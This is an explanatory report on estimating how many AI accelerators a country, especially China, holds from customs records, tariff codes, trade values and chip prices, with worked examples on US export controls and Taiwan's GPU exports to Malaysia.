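# Counting a Country's AI Chips from Customs and Trade Data, and What China's Domestic Chipmaking Hides

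## What is being counted and what a customs record shows

An AI accelerator is a processor built for training or running AI models. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the accelerators in use, and Huawei's Ascend line is the best-known Chinese alternative. Data center owners rarely disclose their equipment, so the number of accelerators in a given country is mostly secret. For its article *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their computing power serves companies based in China, but none gave a figure.

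Customs records are one of the few sources for counting a country's AI chips. Traders must declare almost every commercial shipment that crosses a border, and statistical offices add up the declarations and publish the totals. Most countries make no accelerators, so in principle nearly every accelerator they have was recorded when it was imported. China's accelerators are harder to count because it makes some itself and because American restrictions have given traders a reason to keep imports out of the records.

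### From wafer to server

A factory prints many copies of a circuit on a wafer, which is a disc of silicon. Cutting the wafer separates these copies into dies. An accelerator's compute die does its arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it supply data fast enough to keep it busy. Each stack is made of thin memory dies wired together vertically. A packaging plant mounts the compute die and the memory on a common base and encloses them in a single package. "Chip" here means that finished package. Nvidia's H100 has one compute die and, in its usual version, five working HBM stacks. The later B200 has two compute dies and eight stacks. Huawei's Ascend 910C also has two compute dies, so a count of compute dies can be double the count of chips.

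The package then goes onto a board. Some boards are cards that slot into an ordinary server. In larger systems one board carries eight accelerators, and the server around it adds general-purpose processors, networking, cooling and power. Nvidia also sells whole racks in which 72 accelerators work as one machine.

An accelerator can cross a border as an uncut wafer or bare die on its way to packaging, as a finished chip, on a card or eight-accelerator board, or inside a server or rack. HBM stacks travel separately until a packaging plant joins them to a processor. Customs officers classify goods by what they are when they arrive, so an H100 falls under one tariff code when loose and another when inside a server. The recorded quantity also changes, because a declaration for a server containing eight accelerators normally gives a quantity of one.

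Parts of a single accelerator may cross several borders before the accelerator goes into use. Waugh (2026), in *Trade in AI-Related Products*, found that Mexico and Taiwan together account for about half of all US trade in goods for building and running AI infrastructure. A chip packaged in Taiwan may well enter Mexico for assembly into a server and then enter the United States, so adding up every country's imports would count it twice.

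Accelerators also differ in computing power, so analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of the H100. China probably bought about 1.5 million H20s, a model Nvidia weakened for the Chinese market, and by this measure they come to only about 224,000 H100-equivalents. The conversion is biased because it ignores memory speed. The H20 has unusually fast memory, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 at running finished models. An estimate that doesn't state its unit can therefore be off by a factor of six or seven, even without smuggling.

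### Why outsiders want a count

The most immediate reason is to find out whether US export controls work. The main steps for this subject were:

- October 2022: the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of accelerators above set levels of arithmetic performance and of bandwidth to other chips. The rule covered Nvidia's A100. Nvidia answered with the A800 and H800, which had slower links but roughly the same arithmetic performance as the A100 and H100.
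- October 2023: a revision covered the A800 and H800 as well. Nvidia then designed the H20 and sold it in China until April 2025.
- December 2024: the department extended the controls to HBM sold as separate stacks. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power, considers HBM supply the binding constraint on Huawei's production in the near term.

These dates help identify the chips being counted when a customs record names no model. A lawful shipment of advanced Nvidia chips to China very probably held A800s or H800s in mid-2023, and H20s in mid-2024.

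ChinaTalk argues that without a credible count, any judgment about whether export controls work is guesswork. It estimates that China has access to computing power equivalent to 2.8 million H100s, with a 90 percent confidence range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The estimate shows that China has a substantial supply, but the range is far too wide to tell whether any particular rule reduced it.

A treaty limiting AI development would need a more precise count than ChinaTalk's. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips and their supply chain in preference to searching for secret data centers, partly because the supply chain has few companies. They also warn that several groups of around 5,000 chips could together do a large training run. Cheating on that scale would fall within ChinaTalk's margin of error.

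### The fields of a declaration

The United States and China both set out in regulations what a declaration must contain. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Electronic Export Information data elements* lists the fields for American exports. *海关总署公告 2019 年第 18 号* (2019), Announcement No. 18 from China's General Administration of Customs, lists the fields for Chinese imports and exports. The table shows the American export fields and Chinese import fields that matter for a chip count side by side.

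| Field | US export declaration | Chinese import declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Exporter, any intermediary abroad, final recipient as known at export, and whether the recipient is a user, reseller or government body | Chinese importer, foreign seller, and the final user in China if known |
| Product code | Ten digits | Ten digits, the last two for regulatory purposes |
| Description | English text detailed enough to check the code | Chinese product name, specification and model |
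| Quantity | Whole units, in the measure the tariff schedule prescribes | The official measure, plus the one used in the sale |
| Weight | Shipping weight, including normal packaging | Gross and net weight |
| Value | Selling price at the US port, without onward freight | Unit price, total price and currency, with freight and insurance in separate fields |
| Origin | "Domestic" or "foreign" only | Country of origin |
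| Route | Country of ultimate destination as known to the exporter | Country of dispatch, first and last foreign ports, and destination in China down to the county |
| Controls | License code and, where it applies, export-control classification number | License number |

Neither form has a field for a chip's serial number. The American rules require an identification number only for used vehicles, and the Chinese rules require one for certain imported cars. A declaration can therefore identify a type of product but not an individual unit, so two entries for an H100 server may describe two servers or one server shipped twice.

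Several fields depend on what the person filing the form knows. If an American exporter sells to a foreign distributor and does not know the end user, the regulations treat the distributor as the "ultimate consignee". The country of ultimate destination is likewise the last one the exporter knows of. An honest declaration can therefore list Singapore as the destination of a server that ends up somewhere else.

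The Chinese form is the more revealing of the two. Beijing could use its fields to count lawful imports by model, user and county. The current filing rules, the General Administration of Customs' *中华人民共和国海关进出口货物申报管理规定* (2025), make the records electronic by default, so this could be done without going through paper forms. No foreign analyst has anything close to such a count, even though it would have some gaps because goods entering a bonded zone are recorded under a company in the zone, which may only be storing them.

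### Who can see the data

Most analysts work with aggregate trade statistics, the published totals by product code, partner country and period. Trading partners such as Taiwan and Malaysia publish their own figures for exports to China, so analysts could still use those if Beijing stopped publishing its import figures.

Published customs data are coarse. BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies, reports in *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026) that Chinese customs put imports of integrated circuits and microassemblies at $362 billion for January to July 2026, up 58 percent on a year earlier. That total mixes accelerators with phone processors, memory and the chips in washing machines. Quantities are less useful than values for spotting AI chips. Tom's Hardware reported in *China claims chip exports nearly doubled to $177 billion* (2026) that China exported 179.44 billion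 integrated circuits in the first half of 2026, at an average of about a dollar each. In a flow of that size, 100,000 accelerators would account for one in every 1.8 million chips. At an assumed $25,000 each, they would make up more than 1 percent of the value, which is why estimates usually start from dollars.

More detailed customs codes each cover a narrower mix of goods. Waugh used a language model to sort the ten-digit codes in US trade data by their use in AI infrastructure, and found that such goods made up 23 percent of US imports in 2025. Imports of these goods had grown by 73 percent since 2023, while all other imports had grown by 3 percent. These figures cover a category of goods, though, and don't give a number of chips. Governments can also stop publishing detailed data. The U.S. Census Bureau, for example, began suppressing export figures under certain ten-digit aircraft codes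 with its data for January 2009.

Shipment records describe single consignments, and commercial data firms sell them by subscription. Coverage depends on what each country's customs service releases. The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Information on vessel manifests and summary statistical reports* allows the public to buy 22 fields from ships' cargo manifests, including the shipper, recipient, weight and a description of the goods, but not the value or tariff code. Importers can have their names removed for two years at a time without showing that publication would harm them. The next section of the Code exempts advance data on air, truck and rail cargo from disclosure unless the owner agrees in writing. Accelerators are light for their price and usually travel by air, so the American manifests miss most of them.

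Records from other countries can be much more useful. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 export shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, an average of $268,000 each, which is roughly the price of one eight-accelerator server. C4ADS counted only chips named explicitly in the available documents and says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. Evidence of this kind can prove that a route exists, but it gives only a low minimum for the traffic along it.

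Governments keep the full declarations confidential. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Confidentiality of Electronic Export Information* lets federal agencies use American export filings to enforce export controls and detect violations of laws and treaties, but it bars exporters from giving their official filings to a foreign government for any purpose. The Secretary of Commerce can release filings when this serves the national interest. A separate provision lets US customs exchange information with foreign customs and law enforcement agencies that promise to keep it confidential and use it only for law enforcement.

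US officials can examine every declared American export to China without asking the Chinese government. But a server shipped from a factory in Taiwan to a buyer in Malaysia may never enter the United States. In that case there is no American export declaration, and US officials need help from Taiwan or Malaysia to track the server. Outsiders can see Chinese import declarations, which list models and end users, only if China shares them.

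### From flows to a stock

A customs record describes a movement, while the question is how many chips a country has. The link between them is an accounting identity:

stock = past imports + domestic production − re-exports − retirements

Each term counts finished chips physically in the country, whether loose or installed in a server. A processor packaged in China around a die cut abroad counts only as domestic production, so that it isn't counted twice. Smuggled chips count as imports whether or not anyone declared them. Exports of domestically made chips are subtracted from the total, as re-exports are.

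The United Nations advises statistical offices to record goods that add to or subtract from a country's stock of material resources by entering or leaving its economic territory. The figures should therefore exclude chips that are only in transit. Customs records also omit chips made and used in the same country, and they don't show the loss when a server burns out.

Suppose a country declares imports of 80,000 accelerators, receives another 20,000 by smuggling, makes 40,000, openly re-exports 15,000 and scraps 5,000. It then holds 120,000. An analyst with perfect customs data would subtract the 15,000 re-exports from the 80,000 declared imports and get 65,000.

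Import totals can also overstate how many chips are running in a company's data centers. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, according to C4ADS. Epoch AI cites Bloomberg reporting that suggests the company's Malaysian data centers hold tens of thousands fewer chips than it imported. The missing chips may have left the region or may be in a warehouse.

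Since the identity adds up all past years, an estimate also needs a starting date. Epoch AI, which derives Nvidia's shipments from the company's revenue and chip prices instead of customs data, starts in 2022 because it considers later sales to cover a very large majority of the existing stock. That seems reasonable for the world but slightly less so for China, because a 2022 start would leave out some of the A100s that Chinese buyers acquired between 2020 and October 2022. ChinaTalk estimates that they acquired about 198,000 in that period, roughly a tenth of all the accelerators it thinks they bought lawfully abroad.

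Retirements are the term with the least evidence, and ChinaTalk does not subtract worn-out chips. If 5 percent of working chips failed each year, about 81 of every 100 would still work after four years, so this omission could matter for older chip models.

Computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad falls outside the identity because the chips are in other countries. ChinaTalk estimates it at about 1.03 million H100-equivalents, the largest item in its count. The chips inside China add up to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents: 904,000 from domestic makers, 452,000 smuggled and 460,000 bought lawfully from foreign companies. If those figures are roughly right, honestly declared imports account for about a quarter of the computing power in China.

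## Choosing the tariff codes that contain AI accelerators

Every commercial customs declaration carries a product code, so an estimate from published trade totals depends on which codes the analyst includes. The codes come from the Harmonized System (HS), a list of goods that the World Customs Organization (WCO) revises every few years. More than 190 customs administrations use the HS, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2025), and the first six digits of a code mean the same thing in all of them.

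The list has no six-digit code for AI accelerators. An accelerator normally falls under one of four codes, depending on how fully assembled it is, and all four also cover goods that are far more common. Customs rulings are the best evidence of which products belong under which code. An importer who is unsure of a code can ask customs to decide, and the published answers describe real products, often down to the model number.

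### The four candidate codes

HS 8542.31 covers integrated circuits that are "processors and controllers, whether or not combined with memories". A loose accelerator package would normally fall under this code, even when its compute die shares the package with HBM. HBM stacks shipped separately fall under a memory code. HS 8542.31 also covers phone and laptop processors. The American version of the code, as reproduced in HTS Hub's *Harmonized Tariff Schedule* (2025), begins with 8-bit and 16-bit microcontrollers, which are used in devices such as thermostats.

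HS 8473.30 covers computer parts, and in the United States it includes boards that carry a GPU (graphics processing unit, the type of chip Nvidia sells as an accelerator) but no CPU (the general-purpose processor that runs a computer). The clearest authority is *Atlas Power LLC v. United States* (2026), a lawsuit over import duties on Nvidia boards that Atlas Power, a cryptocurrency-mining company, imported from China in late 2021. Each board carried a GA100 GPU, a design Nvidia also uses in the A100. Judge Lisa Wang ruled that the boards were computer parts because they could do nothing until plugged into a machine with a CPU.

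The government's lawyers had argued for 8543.90, a code for parts of electrical machines that fit nowhere else. They said Atlas's servers were not computers because their software only mined cryptocurrency. Wang rejected this because the owner could have installed a different operating system. The argument had some support, though, since U.S. Customs and Border Protection had put a Bitcoin-mining machine under the neighboring code 8543.70 in *Protest and Application for Further Review No 3195-2018-100147* (2020). A machine that can do only one job may therefore fall outside all four candidate codes.

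U.S. Customs and Border Protection (1996) classified a graphics accelerator board for personal computers under 8473.30. The code still covers both data center hardware and consumer goods. In *The tariff classification of an External Graphics Processing Unit from Taiwan* (2025), the agency applied it to a box that contains an Nvidia RTX 5090 and attaches to a laptop for gaming, image generation or 3D modeling.

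Some entries under 8473.30 look like accelerators but contain no AI chips. SambaNova, an American AI chip company, designed a rack-mounted accelerator that entered the United States without its processors. *The tariff classification of the Reconfigurable Dataflow Unit from China* (2022) treated the chassis as an incomplete machine and classified it as a part. Anyone counting chips from the product description alone would have included processors that were not in the shipment.

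HS 8471.50 covers processing units, including most AI servers. Whether a product has a CPU usually determines whether it falls under this code or 8473.30. *The tariff classification of a motherboard from China* (2019) classifies a motherboard with a processor already fitted under 8471.50, while *The tariff classification and country of origin of a motherboard from Taiwan* (2021) classifies a desktop motherboard of a type sold without one under 8473.30. Adding GPUs to a machine that has a CPU does not change its code. The Dell server in *The tariff classification of a data processing server from Poland* (2026) can hold up to six GPUs and falls under 8471.50 with all six installed or with none.

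HS 8471.80 covers other computer units. HMRC, Britain's tax and customs authority, used it in *Information for ruling 600013700* (2025) for a video capture card that plugs into the same kind of slot as many GPU cards. Capture cards and GPU cards do different work, so the ruling doesn't prove that Britain and the United States classify GPU cards differently. But it suggests that an analyst using British data should check 8471.80 before assuming that every plug-in card is under 8473.30.

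### How one GPU changes code

Suppose 8,000 accelerators leave the factory as loose chips. Country A mounts them on boards that hold eight each, Country B builds the boards into servers, and Country C runs the servers. The table shows how many accelerators each country would appear to have gained if an analyst subtracted exports from imports under a single tariff code.

| Country | Imports | Exports | Accelerators it keeps | Count from 8542.31 | Count from 8473.30 | Count from 8471.50 |
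|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8,000 chips | 1,000 boards | 0 | 8,000 | −8,000 | 0 |
| B | 1,000 boards | 1,000 servers | 0 | 0 | 8,000 | −8,000 |
| C | 1,000 servers | None | 8,000 | 0 | 0 | 8,000 |

Under each of the three codes, the same 8,000 accelerators appear in a different country. An analyst who uses all three codes and subtracts exports gets the right count for every country, but adding up the three countries' imports counts each accelerator three times and gives 24,000.

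Atlas's boards are a real example of the first step. They were Chinese products, so a factory in China had probably received the GPUs as loose chips and mounted them. A count of China's loose-chip imports in 2021 would have included those GPUs even though they soon left for the United States under 8473.30.

A GPU can also cross two borders under the same code. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2026) covers the GB300 NVL72, one of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks. Its 18 compute trays come from Taiwan, and each already has two CPUs and four GPUs, so they enter Mexico under 8471.50. Workers in Mexico install them in a rack with cooling, power and networking equipment, and the finished rack enters the United States, also under 8471.50. The 72 GPUs appear as 18 units in Mexico's imports and as one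 unit in American imports. Restricting the search to one code doesn't remove this duplicate, so the analyst has to subtract Mexico's exports.

### Digits beyond the sixth

Countries can add their own digits to the six-digit codes, and the extra digits sometimes help. The American schedule separates printed circuit assemblies, such as Atlas's boards (8473.30.1180), from other computer parts, such as the RTX 5090 box and the SambaNova chassis (both 8473.30.5100). An analyst of US imports can therefore keep the boards and drop most of the boxes.

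The extra digits are less useful for servers. The GB300 rack and the Dell server have the same ten-digit code, 8471.50.0150, as the board in *The tariff classification of a motherboard from China* (2026), which has a combined CPU and GPU and is made for a very small PC. Two entries under this code may differ in value by a factor of thousands.

These distinctions are also specific to each country. The ending "1180" refers to circuit boards only in the American schedule, and another country may divide 8473.30 differently or not at all. Any comparison between one country's exports and another's imports must therefore use the six-digit codes. US data can show what share of US imports under 8473.30 is boards, but applying that share to Chinese imports would be a guess.

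Long codes are hard to compare even within one country. The United States has one schedule for imports and another, called Schedule B, for exports, and a change to one may not appear in the other. The U.S. International Trade Commission's *484(f) Committee Changes to the HTS and Schedule B* (2026) split power inverters into six groups by wattage for imports only, and transformer parts into four groups for exports only. Codes also change over time. The same list deleted the old inverter code, so anyone tracking inverter imports past July 2026 has to add six new codes together. The European Union revises its seventh and eighth digits every year, according to *HS 2028*, a guide from the trade-software company AEB.

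### Waugh's AI-related goods

Waugh, an economist who advises the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, sorted the whole US tariff schedule instead of looking up the code for one product. He used a language model to grade more than 18,000 products by their relevance to AI, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Much more than microchips*. The resulting group made up 23 percent of US imports in 2025, up from 15 percent in 2023, Axios reported in *The AI boom's hidden cost* (2026).

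Imports of AI-related goods began to diverge from all other imports in early 2024, as spending on data centers rose. This timing suggests that the model identified goods whose trade follows AI investment. Waugh calculates that the US goods trade deficit would have been nearly $200 billion smaller in 2025 without the AI boom.

For counting chips, however, the group is far too wide. It includes transformers, cooling equipment and telecoms gear because data centers need them, even though a cooling unit, for example, contains no accelerators. México, ¿Cómo Vamos? (2026), a Mexican think tank, reports that four categories, including electrical power, networking and telecoms, and cooling, make up nearly 95 percent of the goods most relevant to AI.

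The method also includes or excludes each code as a whole. Including 8471.50.0150 means counting every small PC motherboard that shares the code with the GB300 rack. A cooling unit bound for a hospital also counts if data centers use equipment under the same code. Dividing the group's total value by any price per chip therefore cannot give the number of accelerators.

Waugh's method is more useful for listing candidate codes. Few analysts could read 18,000 descriptions, and a model may find a code they would have missed. Customs rulings can then show which of them contain accelerators. Analysts would still have to redo the list for every other country, since the list's ten-digit codes are American.

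### Codes that separate chips by performance

A tariff code that recorded computing power would remove much of this difficulty. The United States came close in January 2026, when President Trump imposed a 25 percent duty on certain advanced chips. The text is in the Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). It applies to goods under 8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30 that are or contain a chip within one of two performance ranges:

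- total processing performance between 14,000 and 17,500, with memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second
- total processing performance between 20,800 and 21,100, with memory bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes per second

Total processing performance is a chip's peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its score is about 15,800. Its memory bandwidth is 4,800 gigabytes per second, which puts it in the first range. AMD's MI325X fits the second range. A White House fact sheet named these two chips as the targets, according to the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced*.

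The ranges are so narrow that they miss most other accelerators. The H100 has the same processing score as the H200, but its bandwidth of 3,350 gigabytes per second is too low. The B200 scores about 36,000, well above both ranges. Importers of either product use the additional code 9903.79.02, which also covers gaming cards and ordinary servers. The duty doesn't cover code 8542.31, so it doesn't apply to a loose H200 package imported under that code.

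Even so, the measure could help American officials count H200s. Importers of covered goods must use one of several additional codes, depending on the goods' purpose. Large US data centers, repairs, research, startups, consumer products, civil industry and the public sector each have an exempt code. Chips imported for resale abroad qualify for none of these exemptions, and the proclamation bars refunds of the duty when goods are re-exported. Entries charged the full 25 percent, under 9903.79.01, should therefore include H200s passing through the United States and those bound for data centers too small to qualify for the exemption.

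There is little sign of an international equivalent. The next edition of the Harmonized System takes effect on January 1, 2028, with 428 new subheadings. The World Customs Organization's summary, *Amendments effective from 1 January 2028*, highlights vaccines, dietary supplements and plastic waste but doesn't mention accelerators or computing performance. The European Commission lists semiconductors among the products whose classification the new edition updates, but it doesn't mention performance either. The following edition is due in 2033, so a six-digit accelerator code is unlikely before then. The U.S. International Trade Commission (2025) has already asked the public for proposals for that edition.

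A single country could add its own codes sooner. The United States already sorts inverters by a technical rating, and it could sort AI accelerators by processing performance in much the same way. But its July 2026 changes added no codes under 8471 or 8473.

### Choosing a narrow or a wide basket

The choice of codes depends on whether the estimate is meant as a lower or an upper bound on the number of accelerators a country received. A lower bound might count only shipments under 8471.50 from suppliers known to make AI servers. An upper bound should count shipments under all four codes from every supplier, plus 8543 if single-purpose machines matter.

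Suppose a country's imports look like this:

| Code | Total imports | Of which accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | $10 billion | $8 billion |
| 8473.30 | $6 billion | $3 billion |
| 8542.31 | $20 billion | $2 billion |
| 8471.80 | $1 billion | None |

The true value of accelerators is $13 billion. The narrow basket gives $10 billion, which is 23 percent too low, while the wide basket gives $37 billion, nearly three times too much. The narrow basket leaves out $5 billion of accelerators but includes $2 billion of ordinary servers, and because these errors partly cancel, its total looks more accurate than it is. The narrow total is a true minimum only after the analyst removes the ordinary servers. The wide total is a true maximum only for goods declared under their proper codes.

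A narrow basket of codes can also give a false trend. If a country starts building its own servers, imports under 8471.50 may fall while imports of boards and loose chips rise. When the narrow total drops and the wide one doesn't, an analyst should check whether the goods have changed form before concluding that fewer accelerators are arriving.

For a country that only uses AI servers, 8471.50 is usually enough, with 8473.30 added if local companies install boards. Counting China's chips requires all four codes because its factories build servers from imported parts. It also requires subtracting exports, and the method works worst at this step because China exports so many ordinary computer parts that its net trade under 8473.30 can be negative even in a year when it imports large numbers of GPU boards.

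## Turning trade values into a number of chips

Once an analyst has chosen the tariff codes, the published figures give a total in dollars. The count then follows from a short formula:

chips = declared value × accelerator share ÷ price per accelerator

The accelerator share is the fraction of the declared value that comes from accelerators rather than laptops, gaming cards and other goods the codes cover. If a country imports $1 billion of goods, accelerators make up 80 percent of that value, and each accelerator costs $40,000, the country has imported 20,000 accelerators.

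The share and the price have to treat servers the same way. Suppose a server costs $280,000 and contains eight GPUs worth $25,000 each. An analyst can count the whole server as accelerator value and divide by $35,000 per GPU, or leave out the other parts and divide the remaining $200,000 by $25,000. Both methods give eight GPUs. Dividing the full $280,000 by the $25,000 chip price gives 11.2, which is 40 percent too many.

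### Declared quantity and weight

Many countries publish quantities as well as values, which might seem to make the formula unnecessary. But a "unit" can be a card with one GPU or a rack with 72. Here is a made-up month of imports:

| Goods | Units | Value | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-GPU cards | 10,000 | $300 million | 10,000 |
| Eight-GPU servers | 1,000 | $280 million | 8,000 |
| 72-GPU racks | 100 | $300 million | 7,200 |
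| Laptops | 100,000 | $80 million | 0 |
| Total | 111,100 | $960 million | 25,200 |

The declared quantity is more than four times the number of GPUs, but removing the laptops leaves 11,100 units, less than half the number of GPUs. Dividing the full value by $34,000 gives about 28,200 GPUs, which is 12 percent too many. Removing the laptops first reduces the error to 3 percent. Laptops distort the value much less than the quantity because they are cheap.

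Weight can help estimate the accelerator share. Nvidia's DGX H100, an eight-GPU server, weighs about 130 kilograms. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that a similar server sold for about $280,000, which is roughly $2,150 per kilogram. Nvidia's 72-GPU GB200 rack weighs about 1,360 kilograms and costs $3.2 million to $3.5 million, according to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. That is $2,350 to $2,570 per kilogram. The rack costs about twelve times as much as the server, but its value per kilogram is similar.

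Suppose that ordinary computers average $400 per kilogram and AI servers $2,150, and that a country's imports average $1,000. AI servers must then make up about 34 percent of the weight and 74 percent of the value. This works only if the imports contain nothing else. Loose processors and memory modules can be worth far more per kilogram than a server, so a few crates of either would make the estimated AI share too high, while heavy packaging would make it too low.

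### Choosing a price

No public price list exists for most accelerators, so analysts piece prices together from press reports, analysts' estimates and remarks by executives. Epoch AI has collected many of them:

| Product | Price per GPU |
|---|---|
| H20, 2024 and 2025 | $10,000–15,000 |
| H100 or H200, 2025 | $22,000–30,000 |
| GB200, without most of the rack | $33,000–42,000 |
| GB200, as part of a full rack | $44,000–49,000 |
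| GB300, as part of racks reportedly bought by Apple | $51,000–55,000 |

Using the wrong model's price can make a count wrong by a factor of two. China imported almost $18 billion of H20s before the US ban, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). At $12,000 each, that is about 1.5 million chips. An analyst who assumed they were H100s at $25,000 each would count about 720,000.

Some records give both a value and a number of chips, which makes them useful for checking the price per chip. Megaspeed's imports of at least $4.6 billion contained at least 136,000 GPUs, or about $34,000 each. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. Smugglers' prices are less suitable. Epoch AI puts resale prices at up to twice the manufacturer's price, so dividing an ordinary customs value by a resale price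 would undercount the chips.

The declared value also depends on who is selling to whom. Epoch AI points out in an analysis of American GDP figures that finished servers enter the United States at a price that includes Nvidia's value added. A loose chip moving between two of Nvidia's contractors might be declared at a much lower value, closer to its manufacturing cost, which Epoch AI estimates at about $6,400 for a B200. If customs values were near that figure, dividing them by $34,000 would miss about four of every five chips.

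### Taiwan's GPU exports to Malaysia

Taiwan's exports to Malaysia are a good flow to try the formula on because ordinary computers cannot easily explain their rapid growth. The best-known figures come from a post by an anonymous X user, @kakashiii111, which Nenni reproduced in full in *Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Malaysia Break New Record*. Citing Taiwanese government data, the post puts Malaysia's GPU imports from Taiwan at $817 million in 2022, $1.28 billion in 2023 and $4.88 billion in 2024. For 2025 it gives $1.12 billion in January, $627 million in February, $1.96 billion in March and $2.74 billion in April, a total of about $6.45 billion.

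Three prices cover most of the plausible range. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had earned $100 billion from 4 million Hopper GPUs (H100s and H200s), which implies $25,000 each. Megaspeed's average is $34,000. A price of $45,000 fits full racks of newer Blackwell GPUs, and Tom's Hardware puts Blackwell accelerators at around $50,000 each. The table shows the number of GPUs at each price for three accelerator shares.

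| Accelerator share | At $25,000 | At $34,000 | At $45,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 258,000 | 190,000 | 143,000 |
| 80 percent | 206,000 | 152,000 | 115,000 |
| 50 percent | 129,000 | 95,000 | 72,000 |

The assumed price affects the count most, because accelerators probably make up more than 80 percent of the trade value. Going from the lowest price to the highest cuts the count by 44 percent. Halving the accelerator share would cut it by 50 percent, but a share as low as 50 percent is hard to believe. All goods in the series, including any accelerators, averaged $68 million a month in 2022. For half of the 2025 value to be other goods, such as gaming cards, those goods would have had to reach about $806 million a month, nearly 12 times the 2022 total. With an accelerator share of 80 percent, they would have had to reach $322 million a month, nearly five times the 2022 total, which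 is conceivable in a country building data centers at Malaysia's pace.

The result would be different for a broader code. Loose accelerators may be 10 percent or 30 percent of China's processor imports, and that difference alone would change the count by a factor of three.

Nvidia's sales mix also provides some evidence about the price. By Epoch AI's figures, Blackwells made up nearly 70 percent of Nvidia's compute revenue from February to April 2025, and H20s, which Nvidia designed for China, made up about 13 percent. Blackwells were therefore about 80 percent of the revenue excluding H20s. At $37,000 per Blackwell and $26,000 per Hopper, the average price is about $34,000. It would be higher if Taiwan was shipping complete servers, since the declared value would then include their other parts. If Malaysia's purchases resembled Nvidia's overall sales, then with a share of 80 to 100 percent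 and a price of $34,000 to $45,000, it received about 115,000 to 190,000 GPUs.

These are gross imports, and Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* suggests that some of the GPUs may have continued to China.

Fewer chips can provide more computing power. A B200 does about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100. If the whole $6.45 billion went on Blackwells at $45,000 each, Malaysia received about 326,000 H100-equivalents. If it went on Hoppers at $25,000 each, Malaysia received 258,000, despite getting 80 percent more chips. For an analyst estimating computing power, pairing the right price with the right model therefore matters more than the price itself.

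### How well Taiwan's own figures support the total

Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* and TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) both trace the $6.45 billion figure to the same X post, so much of the press coverage of it isn't independent evidence.

But other readings of the Taiwanese data come close to the post's figures. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia*, which draws on Taiwan's International Trade Administration, gives $1.874 billion of computer systems for March 2025, 4 percent less than the post. Beven, in *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear*, an article from *The Economist*, puts GPU exports to Malaysia at $3.6 billion for the first quarter, compared with a total of $3.71 billion for the post's first three months.

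TrendForce gives a much higher trade administration figure of $2.401 billion for March, but this is probably the April figure with the wrong label. TrendForce compares it with $161 million in the same month of 2024, whereas Tom's Hardware gives $402 million for March 2024. TrendForce also published on May 12, when April data could already have been out. If the figure is for April, it is 12 percent below the post's $2.74 billion. Lowering the whole series by the same proportion would reduce the middle estimate only from 190,000 chips to about 166,000.

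The sources also differ in what their figures cover. Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher, wrote that exports under HS 8471.80 showed patterns consistent with AI chips. Tom's Hardware says its total covers everything under heading 8471, from cheap laptops to AI servers. Heim's post gives the larger figure for March, but a subheading's total can't exceed that of the heading that contains it. If the post counted only 8471.80, the difference must have another cause, which could be revisions, currency conversion or the treatment of re-exports.

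The right price per GPU also depends on the customs code. If Taiwanese exporters use 8471.80 for GPU boards, the right price is that of a board, which is lower per GPU than that of a server. SemiAnalysis put the 2023 price of an H100 at about $24,000 per GPU on a board and $34,000 per GPU in a server.

Later statistics are less specific, but they show that the boom continued. Taiwan's exports of all goods to Malaysia rose by 89.6 percent in 2025, according to the bank ING. Business Today's *Taiwan's Surging Exports Spillover To Malaysia's E&E Sector* (2026) reports that Taiwan's worldwide exports reached a record $82.4 billion in August 2026. They totaled $574.3 billion for January to August, up 44.2 percent on a year earlier. *Is Taiwan's AI engine on fire?* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that data-processing machines made up 33.5 percent of that, or about $192 billion. None of these figures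 can extend the Malaysian GPU series, because ING's covers all products and the rest cover all destinations. Updating the estimate requires the 2026 figures for Malaysia under the same code as before.

Converting 2026 trade values into chip counts also requires 2026 prices. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's August exports hit record high on AI-related demand* (2026) reports that Taiwan's finance ministry attributed the record partly to higher prices for electronic products. Hong Kong government statistics (2026), which separate changes in price from changes in volume, show that from January to May 2026 the prices of Hong Kong's imports from Taiwan rose by 9.1 percent while the volume fell by 3.8 percent. An analyst who divided the value of those imports by last year's prices would have reported about 5 percent more goods instead of 3.8 percent fewer. The Hong Kong figures cover all goods, so they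 can't supply a price for accelerators, but they show how large the error can be.

The product mix has changed too. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's TPUs, a rival type of accelerator, in the third quarter of 2026. Dividing a shipment's value by an Nvidia price would give the wrong count if the shipment contained TPUs.

### Looking for expensive chips in average prices

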